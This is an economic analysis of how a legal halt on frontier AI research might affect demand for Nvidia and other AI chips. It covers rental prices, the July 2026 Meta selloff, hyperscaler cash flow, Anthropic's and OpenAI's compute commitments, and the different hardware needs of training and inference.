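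Contract rents for Nvidia's best chips, the B300 and GB300, fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) passes on SemiAnalysis' view that new supply caused it and that demand had not weakened. For most of 2026, buyers with good credit had tied up nearly all new capacity for as long as five years, which left little for anyone who wanted a shorter lease. Three sources of chips were now changing that:

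- An Nvidia programme with smaller cloud companies is bringing more than 600 megawatts into use, mostly for leases of one to three years.
- SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to rent it out on short terms.
- US export controls pushed about 300 megawatts back onto the market, because the owners could no longer rent it to the same foreign customers.

The last of these resembles a very small research halt, because a government rule removed the tenants but left the chips in place. By the ratio of power to chips used earlier, a research halt at the end of 2025 would have freed around 4 gigawatts, roughly the total from all three sources. Much of the supply from those sources will arrive only in 2027, and the prospect of it was enough to lower rents. A halt would free a comparable amount within days, on top of everything already under construction.

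Even when rents fall, buyers keep ordering new chips as long as the chips pay for themselves. SemiAnalysis assumes a GB300 rents for about $12 an hour, and SpaceX's reduced prices of $10 to $12 were close enough for SemiAnalysis to expect good returns on new projects. Dell's chief operating officer expects demand to exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026, while a Goldman Sachs trading head called oversupply the biggest medium-term risk. Dell sells the servers, so its forecast deserves slightly less weight.

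### Spare chips in the wrong place

The model also assumes that any free chip in the fleet can do any job, but real clusters differ in what they can do. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Memphis data center that SpaceX could not get to work properly for its own models and that was worth more as a rental. The site contained several generations of Nvidia chips on an ageing network, and signals took too long to reach two other campuses more than ten miles away.

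If only half of the capacity freed by a research halt suited other work, orders in the middle case would be 0.43 rather than 0.32. Half seems too low, because much of developers' research is already inference, and the chips that do it could probably serve customers without much trouble.

If frontier training stopped, the most expensive clusters might lose the most value. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said in late November that rents were falling for deployments of up to about 5,000 GPUs and rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has such clusters to rent out, so he has an interest in making this claim. If he is right, the clusters still in short supply are the kind that large training runs use, and a halt would end those runs. Musk was also trying to rent GB300s elsewhere to run SpaceX's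 chatbot Grok, so that one of SpaceX's own sites could be used only for training. Under a halt, SpaceX could run Grok at that site instead.

The chips also belong to different companies, and some would take longer than others to refill them. If a cloud company's only tenant were a developer that used 60% of its chips for research, as Anthropic did in 2025, the work left after a research halt would take 21 months to grow enough to fill the company's chips at g = 1.7, compared with six months for the industry as a whole. SpaceX is the nearest real example. Anthropic provided almost a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and can cancel on 90 days' notice after early 2027, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026).

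Chipmakers can benefit when one owner's idle chips are unavailable to others. Suppose that frontier developers' 45% of the fleet could not serve anyone else's customers. The owners of the other 55% would have to order chips for their own growth while some of the developers' chips stood idle, and total orders in the middle case would be 0.39 instead of 0.32. That gain is modest, and it would shrink if rental companies found new tenants for the idle chips, which they would have every reason to do.

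### The Meta scare of July 2026

Investors had the same worry on July 1, 2026, when Bloomberg reported that Meta, which had been one of the biggest chip buyers, was planning to sell spare computing capacity to other companies. If Meta had chips to spare, the shortage might be ending.

The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks chip companies' shares, fell 6.27% that day and another 5.44% the next, according to 智东西's *扎克伯格承认：Meta AI智能体研发不及预期* (2026). The rental companies CoreWeave and Nebius lost 14% and 17%. Meta's own shares rose 8.8% on the news, then fell about 5% the day after. *Meta's best week since 2024, explained by one word* (Dina, 2026) reports that they then gained roughly 15% in the week to July 10, although Meta had not yet sold any capacity. Meta's shareholders liked the idea that it could earn rent from unused chips, but chipmakers' shareholders saw those rentals as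 competition.

Losses varied widely among chip companies after the report that Meta was entering the public cloud market. Nvidia fell only about 1.25% on the first day and Broadcom about 2.2%, while the memory makers Micron and SanDisk fell more than 10% and the toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research more than 9%, according to 智东西's *刚刚，Meta杀入公有云，全球AI芯片股大跌* (2026). The acceleration principle may explain the toolmakers' losses. A chip factory needs more machines only when its output has to grow, so a slowdown in chip orders can eliminate orders for machines. But 中新经纬's *Meta带崩芯片股，是反应过度吗？* (2026) lists the Meta report as one cause among several, along with investors' worries about interest rates and very high share prices.

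According to Cao's *AI computing xstock panic over Meta rumour ‘erroneous’, analysts say* (2026), SemiAnalysis called the panic "erroneous" and predicted that Meta would speed up its purchases. Meta's budget supported that view. The company had raised its planned capex for 2026 by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion, and had signed deals worth over $100 billion with AMD, CoreWeave and Nebius, according to 虎嗅网's *Meta出售过剩AI算力引发AI硬件板块暴跌 算力稀缺叙事动摇* (2026). 虎嗅网 itself thought Meta was looking for a fallback in case it had built too much. Mark Zuckerberg had told shareholders in May that Meta could sell capacity if that happened, and that outside companies were offering to buy some almost every week.

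Chip shares were still sliding on July 17, as ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026) reports, but orders did not fall as feared. Capex at four of the hyperscalers was still up 84% from a year earlier in the quarter that had just begun. One company's spare chips made little difference while everybody's use was growing fast, as the top row of the first table would suggest. The episode is poor evidence that orders would survive a halt, which would free far more capacity and also slow the growth in use. It is better evidence of how quickly investors would react and how badly they might misjudge the result.

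### Two slumps while use was growing

Orders for computing equipment have collapsed before while people used more of it every month. In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies bought cables and routers because they believed internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that it was doubling about once a year, which is still very fast but much slower than the companies had planned for. Sales at Cisco, the largest maker of routers, fell about 30% from the quarter ending in January 2001 to the next, and the company wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory. Its annual sales did not pass their 2001 level until 2005.

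Cisco's customers had also run out of money, and many went bankrupt, so the acceleration principle explains only part of that slump. Nvidia's 2019 slump shows the principle more clearly. Hyperscalers had bought heavily in 2018 and then paused to use what they had. Nvidia's data-center revenue fell 20%, from $792 million in the quarter to October 2018 to $634 million in the quarter to April 2019, while Amazon's cloud revenue was still growing 41% a year. By January 2020, Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue had reached $968 million, well above its old peak.

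Buyers in 2019 still had plenty of money and expected growth to continue, and their pause lasted about a year. Buyers in 2001 had neither, and Cisco needed four years to recover. In the middle case, it would take about 18 months to absorb the freed chips and those on the way. That is closer to the 2019 pause, provided that the hyperscalers could still pay and expected use to grow.

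## Whether buyers could still pay, and what they have already signed

After a halt on frontier training, chip orders would recover only if buyers still had money and wanted to spend it. Together, the hyperscalers could pay for far more chips than the middle case requires. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to rent well over a trillion dollars' worth of computing, but those commitments protect cloud companies much better than they protect chipmakers.

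### How hyperscalers pay for chips now

In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capex at the five hyperscalers was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Operating cash flow is the money a business brings in from customers after paying its running costs. The forecast came true. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in the first nine months of the year the five spent $556.9 billion on capex and generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow. Capex had never exceeded operating cash flow before, in records going back to 2011.

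Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in during the third quarter. 中财网's *北美云厂商Capex激增拖累现金流 但AI订单2.5万亿锁定长期增长* (2026) reports a combined shortfall of $44.7 billion at three companies, presumably the same ones. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, so the four together were about $26 billion short.

The companies have covered the gap in several ways:

- The five cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion over nine months.
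- Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised about $12.4 billion by selling shares and $29 billion by borrowing.
- Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first in dollars since 2017.
- Meta owns only 20% of two data-center projects that should cost $41 billion. It will rent them from 2028 and 2029.
- Oracle raised $20 billion in November, as Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, reports. It is also relying on vendor financing, which is credit from suppliers.

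Amazon and Google both expect to spend considerably more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks four of the hyperscalers will probably spend a trillion dollars between them, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". At the nine-month rate, the combined cash flow of all five is only about $724 billion a year, so unless it grows quickly they will have to borrow a lot more.

A halt would remove much of that need. In the middle case for a research halt, chip spending would fall to 37% of the previous year's level, and capex would drop well below cash flow even if the companies kept building at the same pace. Losing a tenant would make little difference to this for most of them. Anthropic's compute bill, at its third-quarter rate, is about $39 billion a year, or 5% of the five companies' combined cash flow.

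Managers might still prefer to save the money. Google spreads the cost of a server over six years, and servers and networking made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter. If they make up the same share of its planned 2026 capex of roughly $200 billion, they would reduce its reported profit by more than $20 billion a year for six years, whether or not the servers were busy. Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at JPMorgan, has said that investors care "so much more about EPS than FCF" (earnings per share and free cash flow). If so, a company with idle servers would have a strong reason not to buy more, however much cash it had.

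### What a frozen model earns

A halt would spare developers their largest cost, that of making the next model. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August to December 2025. The estimate covers everything OpenAI sold in those four months.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.0 |
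| Inference computing | −4.0 |
| Staff | −1.0 |
| Sales and marketing | −0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | −0.2 |
| **Result before R&D** | **0.3** |
| R&D in the four months before launch | −5.0 |
| **Result after R&D** | **−4.7** |

If OpenAI had spent nothing on a successor, it would have roughly broken even. The rounded figures make its finances look slightly better than the median estimate, which is a 5% loss before R&D, with a 90% range from a 30% loss to a 10% profit. They also exclude the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft, which would have cost another $1.2 billion. The R&D figure is rough too, since nobody can say exactly which experiments belonged to GPT-5.

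The best argument that developers could cover their costs during a halt is that each model would earn money for longer. In its first four months, GPT-5 brought in about $2 billion more than its inference cost. At that rate it would have repaid the $5 billion of R&D in ten months, but competitors caught up before then. During a halt, no competitor could release a better model, so a developer could keep earning from the same one for years. Price competition between similar models would reduce that gain.

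OpenAI could also earn more from its free users. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that these users accounted for 40% to 50% of its inference spending in 2025, and that advertising could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year. Cutting off free users would save money faster, but it would leave nearly half of OpenAI's inference chips idle and could therefore reduce chip orders.

Anthropic is in a stronger financial position than OpenAI was in 2025. Its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion exceeded its entire compute bill, including research, by about $7 billion. It is unclear how much of that bill a halt would make unnecessary, because the available figures conflict. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $9.7 billion for research computing in the first half of the year, which is more than Anthropic's $8.9 billion total for all computing.

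A developer that has agreed to rent a block of chips owes the same amount whether it uses them for experiments or for customers. Stopping research would save it money only on staff and on chips it has not yet agreed to rent.

### What the promise of better models pays for

The opposing argument is that investors and lenders are paying for models that do not exist yet. Sevilla and colleagues point out that even a loss-making model demonstrates progress, which helps a developer attract customers and raise money for the next one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to improve AI, along with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A research halt would make that plan illegal.

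Anthropic was still raising money on those prospects in November. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would bring in $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. The company also told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

Some of Anthropic's financing also depends on growth. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describes up to $20 billion of further financing from Google, part of which Google can defer if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. If a halt slowed both revenue and construction, this money could become unavailable when Anthropic needed it.

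Developers' financial trouble could spread to companies that have never trained a frontier model. Developers' promises to pay rent help landlords and cloud companies borrow for construction, as Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) explains. A bank that doubted a developer could pay its rent in 2030 would charge more for a construction loan in 2027, or refuse it.

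Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different companies. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a long time without new investment. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, OpenAI told investors in July that it expected to burn through $278 billion, so it needs investors to stay confident in its future.

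### What Anthropic has signed

Under a take-or-pay commitment, the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic's prospectus is the best public evidence on such contracts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that, as of the November 10 amendment, the company had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

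Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner give the terms of the main contracts:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a similar breach by Amazon |
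| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a similar breach, or for any block that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX's AI division | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after minimum terms that end in January and March 2027 |
| Google and others, for TPU capacity | Estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery and deployment |

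If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with some exceptions. The three minimums come to $276.2 billion, or about $34 billion a year if Anthropic spreads the payments evenly. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a market site's tally of signed contracts, lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. The tally's total for Anthropic is $671.5 billion, so it evidently leaves out some of the leases.

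Journalists have published very different totals, mainly because they count different contracts:

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $390 billion | The October minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, plus the maximum for SpaceX |
| $475 billion | Cloud purchases from those four and smaller suppliers |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of signed deals, plus the TPU estimate for 2028 to 2031 |
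| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz's overall figure for computing, from the October prospectus |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations in November, without the TPU estimate |

The $390 billion, $475 billion and $750 billion figures come from Kahn. The $567 billion comes from Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, which dates the $417 billion of deals to December 2025. That date is hard to reconcile with Global Data Center Hub, which lists only about $105 billion of purchase minimums and unstarted leases at the time. Mowshowitz's total is close to the sum of three amounts that Global Data Center Hub lists: $265.6 billion of purchase minimums, $321.4 billion of unstarted leases, and about $245 billion added after June. Those categories may overlap, so adding them could count some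 commitments twice.

Anthropic could easily pay the first year's bill. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the company would take in $68 billion over 12 months and owe $70.7 billion for computing and other commitments. Its other costs are about $20 billion a year, judging by the 11% adjusted operating margin that Mowshowitz reports. The shortfall would be about $23 billion, and the company's reserves are more than five times that.

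The commitments are harder to cover from October 2027 to the end of 2030, when they average at least $117 billion a year. Revenue would have to double from its present level to cover them and the other costs. If revenue did not grow, the reserves would run out in early to mid-2029. Cancelling the SpaceX deals, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, could delay that date.

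Anthropic's own customers have promised far less. Kahn reports that about 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its capacity around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts. That partly protects it against a disappointing year, but a legal ban on its research could easily be worse.

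### What OpenAI has signed

OpenAI has published no prospectus, so its obligations are harder to determine. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed contracts, but that total includes some maximum amounts that OpenAI may never reach. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion, Microsoft for $250 billion, and Amazon for most of the rest. Most of the cancellation terms are secret.

The larger figures in the press are for planned spending. OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend around $600 billion on computing, and by July the figure had risen to $856 billion. OpenAI is still signing contracts. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) describes a November agreement for 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years.

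The Oracle contract runs for five years, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). That works out to an average of $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's entire revenue run rate of about $50 billion in November. Payments probably start low and rise, but OpenAI can't meet them without a great deal of growth or outside money.

Oracle said on November 20 that it had all the funding it needed to carry out its agreement with OpenAI, as EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reports. Oracle can therefore afford to build the data centers, but OpenAI may still be unable to afford the rent. Of the five hyperscalers, Oracle probably has the most to lose from a halt, since it has borrowed and sold shares to serve one tenant.

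### From a developer's rent to a chip order

The contract that obliges Anthropic to pay Google is separate from Google's contracts with chip suppliers. Google could need fewer new chips even if Anthropic paid in full.

Take-or-pay contracts give cloud companies a reason to keep ordering chips, because the companies are paid only as they deliver capacity and would lose revenue if they stopped building. During a research halt, however, a cloud company could deliver some of that capacity with chips that its other customers or its own laboratory had stopped using.

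The two sides could also agree to cancel a "non-cancellable" order. Suppose Anthropic owes $100 million for a block of chips it no longer wants, and the cloud company would have to spend $70 million to supply it, leaving a profit of $30 million. If Anthropic offers $40 million to be released, it saves $60 million and the cloud company makes $10 million more than it would have by delivering, so only the chipmaker is worse off.

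The amounts are modest next to the hyperscalers' budgets. Anthropic's minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about 5% of the capex that those three companies and Meta plan for 2026. If developers paid the whole $1.57 trillion in AIStockWire's tally evenly over six years, they would pay about $260 billion a year, a little over a third of that capex.

The hyperscalers' obligations to chipmakers are much less clear. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capex for 2026. It said its long-term agreements cover technical infrastructure, inventory and energy, but Fitzgerald's account doesn't break the total down by supplier or year. If a third of it were firm orders for accelerators, Google alone would have to buy about $300 billion worth, enough to soften the slump considerably. Little is publicly known about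 how far Google or the other hyperscalers can cancel such orders.

Anthropic's chip leases are tied to hardware more directly. It rents equipment from Broadcom for five years at a time, and Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes instead of cash. Interest on the notes is added to the debt each quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic could keep these leases going for a while even if it ran short of cash, and Broadcom would bear the risk that Anthropic never paid.

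The longest contracts are for buildings and power plants rather than chips. Anthropic says its strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". It arranges computing 12 to 18 months ahead, while some of its power and data-center contracts run for 20 years. If demand fell short during a halt, Anthropic would still have to pay for the buildings, but it could delay filling them with chips.

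### Whether a new law would excuse anyone

Zinner covers breaches, undelivered capacity and notice periods in describing Anthropic's exit rights, but mentions no right to leave because the law has changed. Such a right may still exist. The 33 exhibits Anthropic filed with its prospectus do not appear to include the cloud contracts, and Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did publish.

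If a contract doesn't cover government orders, US courts can excuse a party when an order makes it impracticable to do what it agreed to do or destroys the purpose of the deal. They rarely do so when the deal has only become less profitable. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a tenant had leased a site mainly to sell new cars, and the government then restricted car sales because of the war. The Supreme Court of California held the tenant to the lease because the site was still useful for other things.

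A developer would be in a similar position under a research halt. It could still use rented chips to serve customers, so a court would probably make it pay. A cap on chip production, like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, would instead give a supplier a good case for not delivering promised chips that it could not legally make. The legislature could also write relief for either side into the law that imposed the halt.

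### What buyers could cut, and when

| Time since the halt began | Hard to change | Open to cuts |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Firm chip orders placed before the halt; construction well under way; most of Anthropic's $70.7 billion of payments | New chip orders; Anthropic's SpaceX leases, after notice |
| Second year | Minimum payments to cloud companies; five-year chip leases already running | Chips for unfilled buildings; blocks that Microsoft has not delivered; new sites |
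| Third year onwards | Minimums that run to 2033 and 2036; power and building contracts of up to 20 years | Most new accelerator orders, possibly including the TPU capacity planned for 2028 to 2031 |

In the first year after frontier training stopped, deliveries of earlier orders would support chipmakers' sales, and developers could pay most of their bills. Anthropic has the cash, and OpenAI's payments to Oracle have probably not peaked.

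In the second year, the contracts would do less to sustain chip orders. Cloud companies would still collect minimum payments, but they could meet many of their obligations with hardware they already had. Most would have enough cash to order more chips as soon as those freed from training were fully used. Oracle might not, if its lenders had lost confidence in OpenAI.

From the third year, orders would depend mainly on what buyers expected. A hyperscaler that expected use to grow 70% a year would have the money and motive to buy chips even without a contract from a developer, while one that expected 20% growth could wait. If OpenAI stopped paying in the meantime, Oracle would have to find other customers to rent the chips.

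## How chips for inference differ from chips for training

Chips freed by a halt in training can replace new orders only if they also run inference well. Most can, because Nvidia sells the same GPUs for both jobs and other makers' chips have mostly been general-purpose too. But training and inference put heavy demands on different parts of a chip, and some makers now offer chips that are much better at one than the other.

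### What the chips have to do

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a large batch of text through the model and compare its guesses with the real next words. In the backward pass, they go through the model's layers in reverse and calculate how to adjust each weight. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, and the chips have to store intermediate results from every layer for it. Thousands of chips share the work and must combine their adjustments before the next cycle starts, so one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

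Inference needs only forward passes. During prefill, when the chip processes all the input together, it can read a weight from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens. It also saves intermediate results for each token, known as the KV cache or stored context, so it does not have to process the input again.

During decode, each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to run the model again for every token, reading the weights and the stored context from memory each time.

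### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity, as Nvidia defines it, is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte of memory it moves. Every chip has a threshold, which JAX's *All About Rooflines*, part of an online textbook, calls its critical intensity:

critical intensity = peak operations per second ÷ bytes per second from memory

A job that requires fewer operations per byte than this leaves the arithmetic units idle until more data arrives, while one that requires more is limited by the speed of the arithmetic.

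A chip that performs 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision and reads 8 × 10^12 bytes per second has a critical intensity of about 560 operations per byte. When it decodes for a single user, it does one multiplication and one addition with each one-byte weight it reads. That is 2 operations per byte, so the chip uses less than half a percent of its arithmetic capacity. When it decodes for many users at once, it can apply each weight to all of their tokens before it reads the next. About 280 requests have to share each read of the weights to keep this chip busy.

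Prefill doesn't have this problem. Even with one user, an input of 8,000 tokens gives the chip 16,000 operations for each byte of weights, almost 30 times what it needs. Training batches contain even more tokens.

The example uses figures for Nvidia's B200. Nvidia's data sheet lists 36 × 10^15 operations and 64 × 10^12 bytes per second for a server with eight of them, and dividing by eight gives the figures above. The sheet also lists an operations figure twice as high, and this is the only 8-bit figure in the specifications on Nvidia's product page. That figure applies only to models in which half of the weights are zero in a regular pattern. Anyone who used it by mistake would conclude that 560 requests had to share each read.

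On newer chips, more requests have to share each read. Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which had begun shipping by mid-November 2026, performs 17.5 × 10^15 operations and reads 19.2 × 10^12 bytes per second, according to Nvidia's current specifications. Its critical intensity is about 910 operations per byte, so about 460 requests have to share each read. In June, Nvidia was still advertising a memory speed of 22 × 10^12 bytes per second, which would have lowered the number of requests to about 400. Using 4-bit numbers doesn't change the result, because a Rubin GPU performs twice as many operations per second on them and each weight takes up half a byte.

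In practice, chips need even larger batches, because they reach a smaller share of their rated memory speed than of their rated calculating speed. At the efficiencies Epoch AI found for Nvidia's chips, a batch needs about 600 requests rather than 280.

Batch size largely determines the cost of a token. By Epoch AI's formulas, before any allowance for inefficiency, a rack of 72 GB200s produces about 11,000 tokens per second when it decodes for 10 users. Its output peaks at 870 users, at more than 50 times that rate, for the same rent and not much more electricity. A provider with few customers therefore pays far more per token than one with many.

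### What stored context and mixture-of-experts models change

The chip can read the weights once for a whole batch of users, but it has to read each user's stored context separately because their conversations differ. Schreiber, writing for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, treats reading the weights as a fixed amount of work in each decode step, which a bigger batch spreads over more users. Reading the stored context adds work that grows with the batch.

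The data read for each user can become very large when contexts are long. In Epoch AI's example, the open model Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights of half a byte each, so every decode step reads 500 GB of weights. A user with about 8,500 tokens of context adds roughly 0.28 GB. With 128,000 tokens, the same user would add more than 4 GB, and 120 such users would double the amount the rack has to read.

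For this model, decode on its own is never limited by arithmetic, because each extra user adds at least as much reading time as calculating time, on top of the time it takes to read the weights. The rack can keep its arithmetic units busy only by doing prefill for other users at the same time. Kimi's designers had already reduced the problem by compressing the stored context, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic needed to compare a token with earlier ones but gives the chip much less to read.

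Kimi is also a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only some of its weights. That reduces arithmetic but not much reading, because different users' tokens need different weights and a large batch needs nearly all of them. If each token used an eighth of the weights, the B200 would need eight times as many requests to stay busy, or about 2,250. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives a similar figure, about 2,000, for one rack. Mixture-of-experts models also send more data between chips, because the weights a token needs may be on a different chip. ServeTheHome (2026) reports that Google gave this as a reason faster arithmetic was no longer enough.

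Two things, however, make inference more like training. One is speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each read of the weights yields several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the technique triples decode output when memory is the limit and raises whole-system output by 60% to 100%.

The other is long inputs. The arithmetic in prefill grows faster than the length of the input. With a coding agent's typical 25,000 input tokens, Epoch AI's rack reaches its arithmetic limit at 130 users, compared with 870 at 8,000 tokens. But when software reuses stored results for text the agent sent earlier, it avoids much of the prefill, and decode again makes up most of the work.

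### The requirements compared

| Requirement | Training | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number precision | Mostly 8 or 16 bits, with some use of 4 | 4 or 8 bits | 4 or 8 bits; fewer bits also mean less to read |
| Memory size | Large, for weights, adjustments and intermediate results | Moderate | Large, for weights and every user's stored context |
| Memory bandwidth | Moderate | Low | Very high |
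| Links between chips | High capacity across thousands of chips | Moderate | Short delays, across dozens of chips or about a thousand |
| Delay | Matters only if it slows the whole run | Sets the wait for the first token | Sets the speed of every later token |
| Reliability over long runs | Very important | Less important, since another server can repeat a request | Less important, for the same reason |
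| Cost per token | Low, because the batches are huge | Low | High, unless many users share each read |

Reliability matters so much in training because a run uses so many chips. If an accelerator fails once in five years on average, a rack of 72 would have a failure about every 25 days, and a provider could send the affected requests elsewhere. In a training cluster of 9,600 chips, one would fail every four and a half hours, and each time the run might have to restart from its last saved copy.

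Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* uses "goodput" to mean the time that chips spend training, rather than waiting for data, restarting or saving copies. According to ABI Research (2026), Google says its newest training chip spends more than 97% of its time productively. Inference providers have much less use for the engineering behind that figure.

### Nvidia's general-purpose GPU

Nvidia sells Vera Rubin, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs, for both training and inference. Nvidia says that, compared with the GB200, it needs a quarter as many GPUs to train a model and costs a tenth as much per token to run one. The training figure is a projection for one very large model, and the inference figure comes from a single model with fairly long inputs and outputs. Even so, the figures suggest that one design can improve at both jobs.

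A general-purpose GPU hardly uses its expensive high-bandwidth memory during prefill, and most of its arithmetic units sit idle during decode.

Memory bandwidth also limits how fast a GPU can generate tokens for each user. A Rubin GPU takes 15 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, so if the memory is full of weights and stored context, each user gets at most about 67 tokens per second. A provider can go faster by serving fewer users, but each token then costs more. Epoch AI found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per decode step on existing Nvidia chips, which would cap each user at about 200 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

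### A chip for prefill

In 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a GPU specifically for prefill. SemiAnalysis explained that prefill reads too little data to make good use of high-bandwidth memory, so Nvidia gave the chip a smaller amount of cheaper GDDR7 memory. The chip could perform 20 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers but read only 2 × 10^12 bytes per second from memory. To decode efficiently, it would have needed about 2,500 requests to share each read, even before counting stored context.

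That version seems never to have gone on sale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) noted in March that the chip was missing from Nvidia's presentation and that a chip for fast decode had apparently replaced it. By September, Nvidia had revived the chip in a different form, according to the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo (李, *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*).

Kuo expects production of the new version to begin in early 2027. It would have 168 GB of high-bandwidth memory, 58% as much as a standard Rubin GPU, and would calculate nearly as fast, but its links to other chips would have less than half the capacity. Nvidia reportedly recommends one CPX for every Rubin GPU. Kuo estimates that processing the input accounts for more than half of all inference work.

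If Kuo is right, the most specialised prefill chip so far is now close to an ordinary GPU again. The new version could probably handle small training runs. Its slower links would hinder large ones, because chips have fast direct connections only within groups of eight, and traffic between groups goes over Ethernet.

### Groq's chip for fast decode

In December 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a chip startup, in a non-exclusive deal. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) covers the first product. Groq's design keeps the model in SRAM, memory on the processor chip itself. SRAM is very fast but takes up a lot of space, so each chip can hold only a little of it.

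According to Nvidia, one Groq 3 chip holds 500 MB and reads 150 × 10^12 bytes per second, almost eight times as fast as a Rubin GPU. It performs about 1.2 × 10^15 operations per second, so its critical intensity is only 8 operations per byte. Four requests can keep it busy, compared with 460 for a Rubin GPU. A provider can therefore give each user very fast answers without leaving most of the chip idle.

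The drawback is that this takes many chips. At 8 bits each, a trillion weights would fill 2,000 Groq chips, or about eight racks of 256, while four Rubin GPUs could hold them all. To solve this, Nvidia combines the two designs. Rubin GPUs do the prefill, keep the stored context and handle the part of decode that reads it, while the Groq chips do the calculations that use most of the weights. The two exchange results for every token. Jon Peddie Research describes a simpler arrangement in which the GPUs send the stored context to the Groq chips once per turn and the Groq chips do all of the decode.

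In a March 2026 keynote, published in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang recommended Vera Rubin alone for customers who mostly want as many tokens as possible. For those with a lot of coding and other high-value work, he would add Groq to "maybe 25%" of the data center. Rubin GPUs would still do part of the work in that quarter, so Groq chips would make up a smaller share of the total.

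Huang's reason was that a chip has limited surface area. Space used for arithmetic can't be used for memory, so high output and short delays are "enemies of each other". Huang said a Vera Rubin rack does not have enough bandwidth to generate 1,000 tokens per second for each user.

Nvidia claims that adding Groq chips to Vera Rubin gives 35 times as many tokens per megawatt, but the comparison is with the older GB200 at 400 tokens per second. The gain would be smaller at slower speeds and against Vera Rubin alone.

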